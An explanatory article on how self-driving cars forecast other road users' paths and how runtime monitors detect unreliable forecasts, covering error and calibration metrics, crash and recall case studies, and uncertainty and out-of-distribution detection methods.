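# Detecting when a self-driving car's forecasts of other road users should not be trusted

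## How a self-driving car uses forecasts of other road users

Trajectory prediction means estimating where the road users around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. The car needs these estimates because it cannot stop or change course at once. For example, whether it can safely pull out now depends on where an approaching van will be in four seconds. In most designs, a learned model called the trajectory predictor makes the forecasts, and another part of the software, called the planner, uses them to choose the car's path. Some forecasts are wrong, and a few of those would lead the car into danger. Researchers have therefore built monitors, which are separate checks that run while the car drives and raise an alarm when a forecast looks unreliable.

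*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey by Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), dates the division of driving into perception, prediction, and planning and control to the DARPA Grand Challenge of 2004, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US military's research agency. Perception, which works out what is around the car, comes first, followed by prediction, then planning and control. Some newer systems use one network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. The competitive ones typically keep forecasting as an explicit step in the middle, according to the dissertation *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

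### One planning cycle

A cycle starts with data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and, in some cars, radar. Perception software picks out vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and links each one to its earlier sightings to form a track, a short history of its positions, headings and speeds. Errors at this stage carry over into the forecasts. If the tracker swaps two pedestrians, for example, the predictor receives a history that joins part of one person's path to part of the other's. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks omit this problem because they supply clean tracks.

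The predictor turns the tracks and a map into possible future paths for each road user. The planner then looks for a path for the self-driving car, which the field calls the ego vehicle. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a planner that builds a tree of short manoeuvres and picks the trajectory with the lowest planning cost. That cost is a weighted sum that rises when a collision is close in time or when the car passes near others, strays from its reference path, breaks the speed limit or gives its passengers a rough ride. In a planner of this kind, a wrong forecast causes harm by making the cost wrong. For example, if the forecast wrongly keeps the van in its own lane, the planner gives a move into the next lane too low a cost.

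The car then carries out only the first part of its plan before new sensor data extend the tracks and the whole sequence runs again. The two most popular forecasting benchmarks, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, record road users ten times a second, and a car that worked at that rate would replace its plan after a tenth of a second. Frequent replanning corrects many small errors, because a better forecast almost immediately replaces one that was half a metre off. But if the car has already pulled out into a closing gap, a new forecast may come too late.

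How researchers test a planner therefore matters. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) used both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The open-loop tests compared the planner's five-second path with the path the recorded car took. In the closed-loop tests, a simulated car executed the first action of each plan, updated its position and planned again, while other road users followed their recorded paths. The closed-loop tests still left out how real drivers react, such as by braking when a car pulls out in front of them. Many self-driving systems also ignore these reactions, because their planners treat forecasts as fixed. Such planners don't account for others making room, so they tend to drive too cautiously.

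### What a predictor takes in and puts out

*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the usual forecasting task. The predictor receives a road graph, which includes features such as lanes and crosswalks, and the recent history of each relevant road user. For each road user, it outputs K possible paths, each with a confidence score, over a fixed period called the horizon. K is typically 6. On the Waymo benchmark, the predictor receives 1.1 seconds of history and forecasts the next 8 seconds. At ten steps per second, it receives eleven past states for each road user and outputs six paths of eighty positions each.

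The forecast contains six paths instead of one because a road user may have more than one likely course. For example, a car approaching a junction may go straight on or turn right. A single path that minimised the average error over both cases would run somewhere between them, perhaps over the kerb, where no car would drive. Several paths with probabilities let the planner allow for the turn without assuming it.

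Training a model to predict several paths is difficult because each recorded scene has only one future. The common solution is a winner-takes-all rule. For each training example, the software adjusts only the predicted path closest to what really happened, which leaves the other paths free to cover other manoeuvres. The alternative is to train on likelihood, which means adjusting the whole model to assign as much probability as possible to the recorded future.

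The choice of training method affects how far anyone can trust the model's own probabilities. Knoche and colleagues trained a predictor called DONUT in both ways, then used each model's probabilities to pick the six endpoints expected to give the smallest error. If the probabilities are sound, this should reduce the error. The error at the end of the path fell from 1.22 to 1.02 metres with the likelihood version that worked best, but rose slightly, from 1.05 to 1.08 metres, with the winner-takes-all version. So a model can place its best path well and still be wrong about how likely the alternatives are, which is a problem for any monitor that uses those probabilities.

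### How researchers score a forecast

The standard scores are displacement errors. Let d₁, d₂, … d_T be the distances between the forecast and the actual position at each of T time steps. Then

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T and FDE = d_T.

ADE (average displacement error) covers the whole horizon, and FDE (final displacement error) looks only at its end. Here is a forecast of three steps with two candidate paths:

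| | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 | Error at step 3 | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0 m | 1 m | 3 m | 1.33 m | 3 m |
| Path B | 1 m | 2 m | 6 m | 3 m | 6 m |

When a predictor outputs several paths, benchmarks usually score only the best one. The minADE in this example is 1.33 metres and the minFDE is 3 metres. Argoverse 2 also counts a miss when no path ends within 2 metres of the true final position, so this forecast is a miss.

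Best-of-K scoring ignores the probabilities that the predictor assigns to its paths. If the predictor had given path B a probability of 95%, the minADE would still be 1.33 metres, although a planner that relied on the probabilities would have prepared for the wrong path. Some benchmarks add a penalty for poorly assigned probabilities. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2026) notes that all of these scores describe accuracy after the fact, because they need the actual future, and a car on the road has no such ground truth in real time.

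Current predictors are good but far from perfect. In the Waymo results that Knoche and colleagues collected, four recent models (IMPACT, TrajFlow, DriveGPT and ModeSeq) have miss rates between 11% and 12.5%. Their own likelihood-trained model, DONUT-NLL, has a miss rate of 9.0% when they choose its six paths for coverage. This means that for about one road user in eleven, none of the six paths came close enough to the one actually taken. Most of those misses would be harmless on the road. *MoCAR* (2026), one of the latest predictors, also produces six paths and uses Argoverse 2 as its main benchmark.

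Research on monitors often relies on other datasets, and four names recur:

- nuScenes holds city driving from Boston and Singapore, as *DiscoGen* (2026) notes, with raw camera, lidar and radar data. Its prediction set, which *SHARP* (2026) describes, has only two samples a second, with 2 seconds of history and 6 seconds of future.
- nuPlan is for testing planners, and it allows simulated road users to react to the ego vehicle.
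- NGSIM contains highway traffic.
- ApolloScape covers dense, unstructured city traffic, including junctions without signals and areas full of pedestrians.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast can be uncertain because people are unpredictable or because the model has not learned enough. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a car waiting at a junction with no indicator on might turn left or right, and the driver may not have decided yet. More training data will not reveal which way the car will turn, so the best a predictor can do is assign sensible probabilities to both turns.

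Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) gives the example of a snow-covered intersection, which is rare or absent in the training data. Snow changes road grip, visibility and how people drive. In principle, more data would reduce this uncertainty. A scene like this is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the predictor's training data. Wang and colleagues list other examples: animals on the road, pedestrians with mobility aids, an unfamiliar roundabout, and a country where people drive on the other side of the road.

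The two situations call for different responses. At the ordinary junction, a wide spread of paths is correct, and an alarm would be a nuisance. In the snow, the predictor may produce a narrow set of paths that is plausible but wrong. Guo and Su describe such failures as often silent, because accuracy collapses without a rise in the reported uncertainty.

### Counting false alarms and missed failures

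Most monitors produce a score, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a monitor scores eight forecasts. Three of them later prove to be failures, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The other five are harmless and score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. What happens then depends on the threshold:

| Alarm at or above | Failures flagged | Harmless cases flagged | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
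|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0% | 40% |

The false-negative rate is the share of real failures that raise no alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the false-negative rate but increases the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of failures caught on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis.

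AUROC, the area under that curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs, and the failure scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would give 1.

The monitor in the table has an AUROC of 0.80, but it catches every failure only by also flagging 40% of the harmless cases. Some papers therefore add the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of failures, written FPR@95. Even a low false-positive rate can produce frequent false alarms in a car. A monitor that checks one forecast ten times a second, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would on average give one false alarm every ten seconds.

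Farid and colleagues define the two rates as probabilities over random samples of predicted planning cost, so their guarantees do not translate directly into a share of road scenes. These published figures also all depend on what the researchers counted as a failure. They might count a large displacement error, or a task-relevant failure, which is a wrong forecast that makes the ego vehicle's driving worse or less safe.

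### When a monitor can flag a bad forecast

A monitor can first check a forecast when the predictor makes it, by testing whether the scene resembles the training data or whether several copies of the model disagree about it. The monitor has to examine the forecasting itself, because planners act on forecasts rather than raw scenes. Guo and Su (2025) argue in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that a check that examines each sensor frame alone can miss a bad forecast. An early alarm gives the car more time to react. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a warning six seconds ahead leaves it more than 80 metres. But nothing has gone wrong yet at that point, so the alarm only gives the planner reason to suspect the forecast, and a planner that brakes for every unfamiliar scene will brake often.

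The monitor gets better evidence as time passes, because it can compare other road users' measured positions with the forecast ones. At ten steps a second, the error of the first step is known after a tenth of a second, but the ADE over a six-second horizon is known only after the full six seconds. Wang and colleagues consider that delay enough to rule out the approach for proactive detection. That seems too strict, because a monitor need not wait for the end of the horizon. If a car was forecast to stay in its lane but has crossed the line half a second later, the forecast has already failed, and the planner may still have time for a fallback plan such as braking in lane. Guo and Su, in their 2026 paper, accept that some delay is unavoidable and try to minimize it for a given limit on false alarms.

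After a drive, the logs record what other road users did following each forecast. Engineers can then compute the exact errors and ask how much better the car could have driven had it known what the others would do. This information comes too late for the planner, but it helps engineers find the few scenes worth studying. Farid and colleagues used their detector to filter interesting cases out of unlabelled driving logs, and Wang and colleagues propose adding unfamiliar scenes to the training data. Logs also supply the labels for which forecasts failed, and without those labels nobody could calculate the false-negative rate of a monitor that runs in the car.

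## What counts as a failed forecast

Engineers must define failure before they can label the failed forecasts in a driving log. Research on monitors uses the word in at least four senses. The predicted positions may be far from the actual ones (a large displacement error). The forecast's probabilities may not match how often things really happen (miscalibration). The predictor's input may be unlike its training data. The forecast may also have made the ego vehicle drive worse. These failures often but not always occur together, so a monitor that catches one kind can miss another.

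### Four senses of failure

Displacement error is the easiest to measure, but someone has to choose how large an error counts as a failure. Under Argoverse 2's 2-metre rule, an error of 1.9 metres is acceptable whether the other road user is across an empty car park or right beside the self-driving car.

Calibration concerns the probabilities. A predictor is well calibrated if, among all the forecasts to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% come true. Suppose it gives an 80% chance of going straight on to each of 100 cars approaching junctions, and only 60 go straight on. It is then overconfident by 20 percentage points. To get a single figure, engineers can group forecasts by their stated probability and average the gaps:

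ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. Here n_b is the number of forecasts in group b, N is the total number of forecasts, p_b is the group's average stated probability, and f_b is the share that came true. If the predictor also made 100 forecasts at 30% and 35 came true, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

Nobody can show from one forecast that a predictor is miscalibrated, because events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. A predictor can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in some situations. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts at 90% confidence and 900 come true, so its calibration looks perfect. Fifty of the forecasts were about cars creeping out of driveways, and only 25 of those forecasts came true. The other 950 came true about 92% of the time, which kept the overall rate at 90%.

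An unfamiliar input differs from the other failures because it is a property of the scene, not of the forecast. It can be present before the predictor makes a forecast, and that forecast may still turn out to be right, so it is strictly a reason for suspicion. Researchers treat it as a failure because predictors frequently go wrong in such scenes, as Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) point out in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*. There is also no single test for unfamiliarity, since a scene may contain only ordinary vehicles on an ordinary road and still be unusual in the order in which things happen.

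The remaining sense of failure is harm to the ego vehicle's driving, called a task-relevant failure in the previous section. Nakamura and colleagues call it a system-level failure, as opposed to a component-level failure, in which only the predictor fails. They illustrate the difference with three wrong forecasts. In one scene, the predictor forecast that parked cars would turn, which did not affect the ego vehicle. In another, it forecast that a stranded truck would move off, and the ego vehicle collided. In the third, it forecast that nearby cars would change lanes, which made the ego vehicle drive inefficiently, so harm includes needless delay as well as danger.

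The harm a wrong forecast does also depends on the ego vehicle's plan. A wrong forecast about the car in the next lane matters a great deal if the ego vehicle is about to move into that lane, but hardly at all if it is about to turn off the road. Farid and colleagues measure this harm by comparing the planning cost that the forecasts implied with the cost that arose. Nakamura and colleagues measure regret, which is how much better the ego vehicle could have done with hindsight.

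### The same error in two directions

Suppose the ego vehicle and another car are driving side by side at the same speed, with their centres 3.5 metres apart. The predictor forecasts that the other car will go straight for four seconds. In one case, it moves 3.5 metres towards the ego vehicle. In the other, it moves 3.5 metres away. Either way, it is 0.5 metres from its forecast position after one second, then 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres. So in both cases

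ADE = (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5) / 4 = 2 metres and FDE = 3.5 metres.

If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, the gap between their sides is the distance between their centres minus 1.8 metres:

| Time | Displacement error | Gap if the car moves towards the ego vehicle | Gap if the car moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 1.2 m | 2.2 m |
| 2 s | 1.5 m | 0.2 m | 3.2 m |
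| 3 s | 2.5 m | Collision | 4.2 m |
| 4 s | 3.5 m | Collision | 5.2 m |

The errors are equal because displacement error measures distance but not direction. If the ego vehicle does nothing, though, the cars touch after about 2.2 seconds in one case, while in the other the ego vehicle ends up with more room than it planned for. Farid and colleagues use a similar pair of scenes to explain why their detector should raise an alarm only when the other car moves into the ego vehicle's lane.

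The example also shows a problem with fixed thresholds. The displacement error is only 1.7 metres when the cars touch, so a monitor with a 2-metre threshold would raise its alarm after the crash.

Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar difference in outcomes when they tested a small wheeled robot near a pedestrian. The robot once wrongly forecast that the person would walk straight ahead, but it still reached its goal. When it wrongly forecast that the person would block its goal, it and the person collided.

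Direction is only one reason why the senses of failure come apart. The table gives an invented case for each pair:

| This failure | Without this one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large displacement error | Miscalibration | A driver makes a U-turn to which the predictor gave a 1% chance, and about one driver in a hundred does the same |
| Unfamiliar input | Large displacement error | A horse-drawn cart, absent from the training data, keeps to its lane at a steady speed, as forecast |
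| Harm | Large displacement error | A cyclist drifts 0.9 metres towards a car that had planned to pass with 1 metre to spare |
| Miscalibration | Unfamiliar input | At a junction like thousands in the training data, the predictor gives left and right turns 95% and 5%, but drivers split evenly |
| Miscalibration | Harm | The predictor overstates the chance that a pedestrian will cross, while the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light anyway |
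| Unfamiliar input | Harm | A loose horse runs along the far side of a crash barrier |

The reverse also happens, and the most awkward case is harm that follows a well-calibrated forecast. If a predictor correctly gives each car a 1% chance of swerving, about one in a hundred will swerve. Better training cannot remove that risk, and a monitor that checks only calibration or familiarity would not flag it.

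### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had forecast.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains the method. The software classified each object and gave it a typical goal, such as carrying on along its lane. It combined that goal with the object's earlier positions to forecast possible paths. If the classification changed, however, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object in the class "other" had no goal at all, so the software forecast that it would stay where it was. The forecasts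 for the pedestrian changed as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moves along the lane to the left of the test car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
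| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moves along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the test car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves along the test car's lane |

At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers 7 metres in five seconds, so a forecast that the pedestrian would stay still was badly wrong. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always forecast that she would stay out of the test car's path. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second, because the company worried about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

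Perception and prediction were both at fault. The perception software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it repeatedly changed its classification of her. The forecasting software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions after such a change, which erased the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still forecast such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if the perception software kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

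Uber later changed both parts of the forecasting, so that the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber also removed the one-second delay in braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car forecast the crossing from 88 metres away, braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors.

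### Recalls over wrong forecasts

The other evidence comes mainly from recall reports, which manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In the four recalls described here, the company had installed new software across its fleet before filing the report. The companies write these reports themselves and give no raw forecast data, so their explanations are hard to check.

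Two of the crashes happened after a self-driving car reacted to a danger that did not occur. On 3 June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software forecast that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard. The oncoming car instead went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Gizmodo reported two injuries.

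Cruise argued that the forecast was reasonable because the other car was in the right-turn lane, and the police report found its driver most at fault. But the car's speed made a right turn less likely, because the driver would have had to slow down sharply first. Following a curve with a radius of 10 metres at 40 mph (18 metres a second) requires a sideways acceleration of 18² / 10, or about 32 metres per second squared. This is more than three times the acceleration due to gravity, and more than ordinary tyres can provide. Cruise temporarily stopped its fleet from making such left turns and reduced the area in which it operated. On 6 July it released software with better forecasting, which it said would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

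Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a comparable crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), at speeds above 40 mph the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane would keep going, when it would actually stop. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed down and steered right, but the other driver had stopped to let it pass. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the car had stopped in the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi had probably tried to pass behind a car that never moved out of the way.

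In its recall report, Zoox described a car that approached bit by bit, but in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, it described the car as "quickly approaching". A fast approach would be much better evidence that the driver intended to pull out. Zoox paused all its driverless cars. Two days later, after the fault appeared in simulations only above 40 mph, it let them return to slower roads. By 17 April it had updated the software on all its vehicles on public roads.

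These two cases show that forecasting danger is not always the safe choice. If the self-driving car brakes or swerves to avoid a movement that never happens, it may end up in the other driver's actual path.

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit an articulated city bus after its software wrongly forecast the bus's movement. The bus had pulled out in front of the car, and its rear section hid its front section from view. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus was in fact slowing down, and the car braked too late. The obstructed view limited perception, but the rear was still visible, and the forecast failed because the software gave its assumption about the front more weight than the rear's actual movement. Cruise traced the fault to a software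 release of 12 January and updated every car two days after the crash.

Even a small error of this kind can matter. If a bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared, after two seconds it is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 metres behind where a constant-speed forecast puts it. If the bus is directly ahead of the car, those 4 metres can be the whole safety margin.

On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the risk to a wrong forecast of the towed vehicle's motion but does not give the forecast path. In a separate account, Waymo (2024) blamed the persistent mismatch between the directions the tow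 truck and the pickup were facing. It began installing a fix on 20 December 2023.

Two cars made the same mistake about the same pickup within minutes of each other, which suggests epistemic uncertainty, a gap in what the software had learned. If the first collision had come from an unpredictable driver, a second so soon would have been an unlikely coincidence.

### Which failures the crashes involved

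The reports support some of the four labels better than others:

| Crash | Large displacement error | Miscalibration | Unfamiliar input | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Not shown | Yes, in that the design made no allowance for jaywalking | Yes |
| Cruise left turn, 2022 | Yes | Not shown | Possibly: a speeding car in a turn lane | Yes |
| Cruise bus, 2023 | Probably a few metres | Not shown | Possibly: an ordinary bus in a rare sequence | Yes |
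| Waymo pickup, 2023 | Size not reported | Not shown | Very likely | Yes |
| Zoox, 2025 | Yes | Suggested but not measured | Not reported | Yes |

Every case involved harm because a crash prompted each report, so these cases cannot show how often wrong forecasts are harmless. Other figures suggest that most are harmless. Cruise counted one crash of this type in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic, while even the DONUT-NLL predictor misses about one road user in eleven on the Waymo benchmark. These figures come from different systems and measure different things, but the gap between them is very large.

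Miscalibration is the hardest kind of failure to establish. Zoox came closest when it said its forecasts were too confident in a whole class of situations, but it did not publish the probabilities or how often drivers in that position actually pull out. None of the reports describes the training data, so the table uses how rare each situation seems to be as a sign of unfamiliar inputs.

In some other cases, the main problem was perception or collision detection rather than the forecast. Zoox issued another recall in May 2025 because its software could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user close to the car (Zoox, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). This is a perception fault, because a predictor cannot forecast the path of someone it has no track for. Cruise issued a recall over collision detection after one of its cars collided with a pedestrian in October 2023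 and then tried to pull over (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023).

### Cases from 2026

Several robotaxi recalls in 2026 were unrelated to forecasts of other road users. Waymo recalled cars in May because they might drive into standing water, according to NHTSA (2026). It issued another recall in June because cars might enter closed freeway construction zones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed in July, concerned software that might not detect heavy smoke.

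In January, a Waymo car also hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, the predictor had no earlier track of the child to forecast from. A more cautious system could still have allowed for someone stepping out from behind the SUV, but that requires planning for road users the car cannot see.

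The closest candidate for a wrong forecast is an August 2026 recall by Avride, another self-driving company. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) refers to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The wording resembles Zoox's, but here the confidence is in the car's own manoeuvre, not in a forecast about another road user. The recall covers 223 vehicles that might change lanes or merge without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. A wrong forecast of the other driver could cause that, but so could a failure to detect the other car or a planner that accepts too small a gap.

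## Warnings from the model's uncertainty and from unfamiliar scenes

A pickup towed backwards and at an angle is rare, and software that detected it as unfamiliar could in principle have triggered a warning in both Waymo cars before they hit it. Researchers have built several kinds of monitor meant to give such a warning when the forecast is made, before any error is visible. Some measure how uncertain the predictor is, some measure how far the scene is from the training data, and others use a second network trained to estimate how large the error will be. But experiments have found that predictors are sometimes uncertain about good forecasts and confident in bad ones.

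### Disagreement between several models

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five, that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points, so each learns a slightly different solution. Plentiful training data constrain the networks to nearly the same forecast, but their forecasts can differ where data are missing. The spread of the forecasts therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

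Monte Carlo dropout produces several forecasts from one network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally stop using dropout after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they keep using it, so each run on the same scene gives a slightly different forecast.

The arithmetic is the same for both methods, as *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) notes. If M forecasts place a vehicle at positions p₁, p₂, … p_M at some future time t, then

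mean: p̄ = (1/M) Σ p_m

covariance: C_t = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)(p_m − p̄)ᵀ

The covariance is a 2 × 2 matrix that describes how widely the positions scatter in each direction. To get one number from it, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, treat the positions as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and compute its entropy:

H_t = 1 + ln 2π + ½ ln |C_t|

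Here |C_t| is the determinant of C_t, which grows with the area of the cloud. The average predictive entropy (APE) is the mean of H_t over the horizon, and the final predictive entropy (FPE) is H_t at the last step. The names follow ADE and FDE. If the forecasts scatter by 1 metre along the road and 0.5 metres across it, the determinant is 1² × 0.5² = 0.25 and the entropy is 2.1. If the scatter grows to 4 metres and 2 metres, the entropy rises to 4.9.

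Many predictors also give probabilities to manoeuvres, such as turning left or right. With an ensemble, engineers can split the uncertainty about the manoeuvre into two parts. Let H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one manoeuvre has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. Then

total entropy = H(average of the models' probabilities)

data entropy = average of H(each model's probabilities)

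mutual information = total entropy − data entropy

Data entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information, which measures disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. Here is an invented example with two models:

| Scene | Model 1, left/right | Model 2, left/right | Total entropy | Data entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
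| Unfamiliar scene, models disagree | 95% / 5% | 5% / 95% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Unfamiliar scene, models share a mistake | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Of the first two scenes, only the second should trigger an alarm. They have the same total entropy but different mutual information. In the third scene, every score is low, so the car gets no warning. This is a risk because networks with the same design and training data can easily have the same gap.

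### Evidence from a single pass

Evidential networks try to get the same information from one run of one model. Besides the probabilities, the network outputs how much evidence lies behind them. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, applied the idea to CoverNet, a predictor that chooses among a fixed set of candidate paths. For each path c the network outputs a positive number α_c, and

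probability of path c = α_c / α₀, where α₀ = Σ α_c.

The sum of the values, α₀, is the total evidence. With two paths, values of 50 and 50 give each a probability of 50%, and so do values of 1 and 1, but α₀ is 100 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The evidence comes from a density estimate:

α_c = 1 + N_c × r(z | c)

The network first compresses the scene into z, a handful of numbers. The function r is the density, near z, of training examples that followed path c, and N_c reflects how many such examples there were. When z is far from all the training examples, r approaches zero and every α_c falls to 1. Itkina and Kochenderfer used 64 candidate paths, so a completely unfamiliar scene has α₀ = 64. They also computed the evidence separately for the road user's past motion, the road layout and the surrounding traffic, then averaged the three. Engineers can check each of the three values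 to see what is unfamiliar. At a roundabout, for example, the evidence for the road layout dropped sharply.

They tested the method on nuScenes in two ways. In one test, they trained on road users that had covered less than 10 metres in the past second (36 km/h) and treated faster ones as unfamiliar. In the other, they trained on Singapore scenes without roundabouts and treated Boston scenes with roundabouts as unfamiliar. The AUROC here measures how well each score separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes:

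| Score | Faster traffic | Boston roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of 5 models | 0.693 | 0.552 |
| Disagreement of 10 models | 0.913 | 0.553 |
| Evidence, averaged over three parts | 0.955 | 0.838 |

The evidential network did best in both tests, though its forecasts were slightly less accurate. In the speed test, its final displacement error on familiar data was 10.2 metres, compared with 9.5 metres for the unmodified CoverNet.

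Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, extended the approach to predicted positions. For each coordinate at each time step, their network outputs a position γ and three further numbers, ν, α and β, from which

aleatoric uncertainty = β / (α − 1)

epistemic uncertainty = β / ((α − 1) ν)

With α = 3 and β = 2, the aleatoric part is 1 square metre. The epistemic part is 0.25 square metres if ν is 4, and 2 square metres if ν is 0.5. During training, a penalty equal to the size of the error times (2ν + α) discourages the network from outputting high evidence for wrong predictions. In Marvi and colleagues' design, the network outputs ν directly, so the value of ν in an unfamiliar scene depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, whereas in Itkina and Kochenderfer's design the evidence has to fall once z is far from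 the training examples.

### Density of the predictor's internal features

A monitor can also leave the forecast aside and ask only whether the scene looks familiar to the predictor. Most predictors contain an encoder, which turns the tracks and map into a list of numbers called features, and a decoder, which turns the features into paths. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, recorded the 128 features that the encoder of a predictor called HiVT produced for each training example. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to them, which is a sum of bell-shaped clouds that together describe where the features usually lie. The score for a new scene with features h is

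score = −ln q(h), where q(h) = Σ φ_c N(h | μ_c, C_c).

Each cloud c has a weight φ_c, a centre μ_c and a covariance C_c. Wiederer and colleagues used six clouds. A scene scores ln 1000, or about 6.9, higher than a typical scene if it lies in a region a thousand times less dense.

The density score was tested on Shifts, a dataset made for the purpose. Its training set has 388,406 recordings from Moscow in dry weather. Of the 36,804 test recordings, 9,939 come from other cities, such as Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, or from rain and snow. The density score separated these from the other test recordings with an AUROC of only 56.8%. It still beat every earlier method in the comparison, including ensembles of five models, which scored 52.1% and 50.9%.

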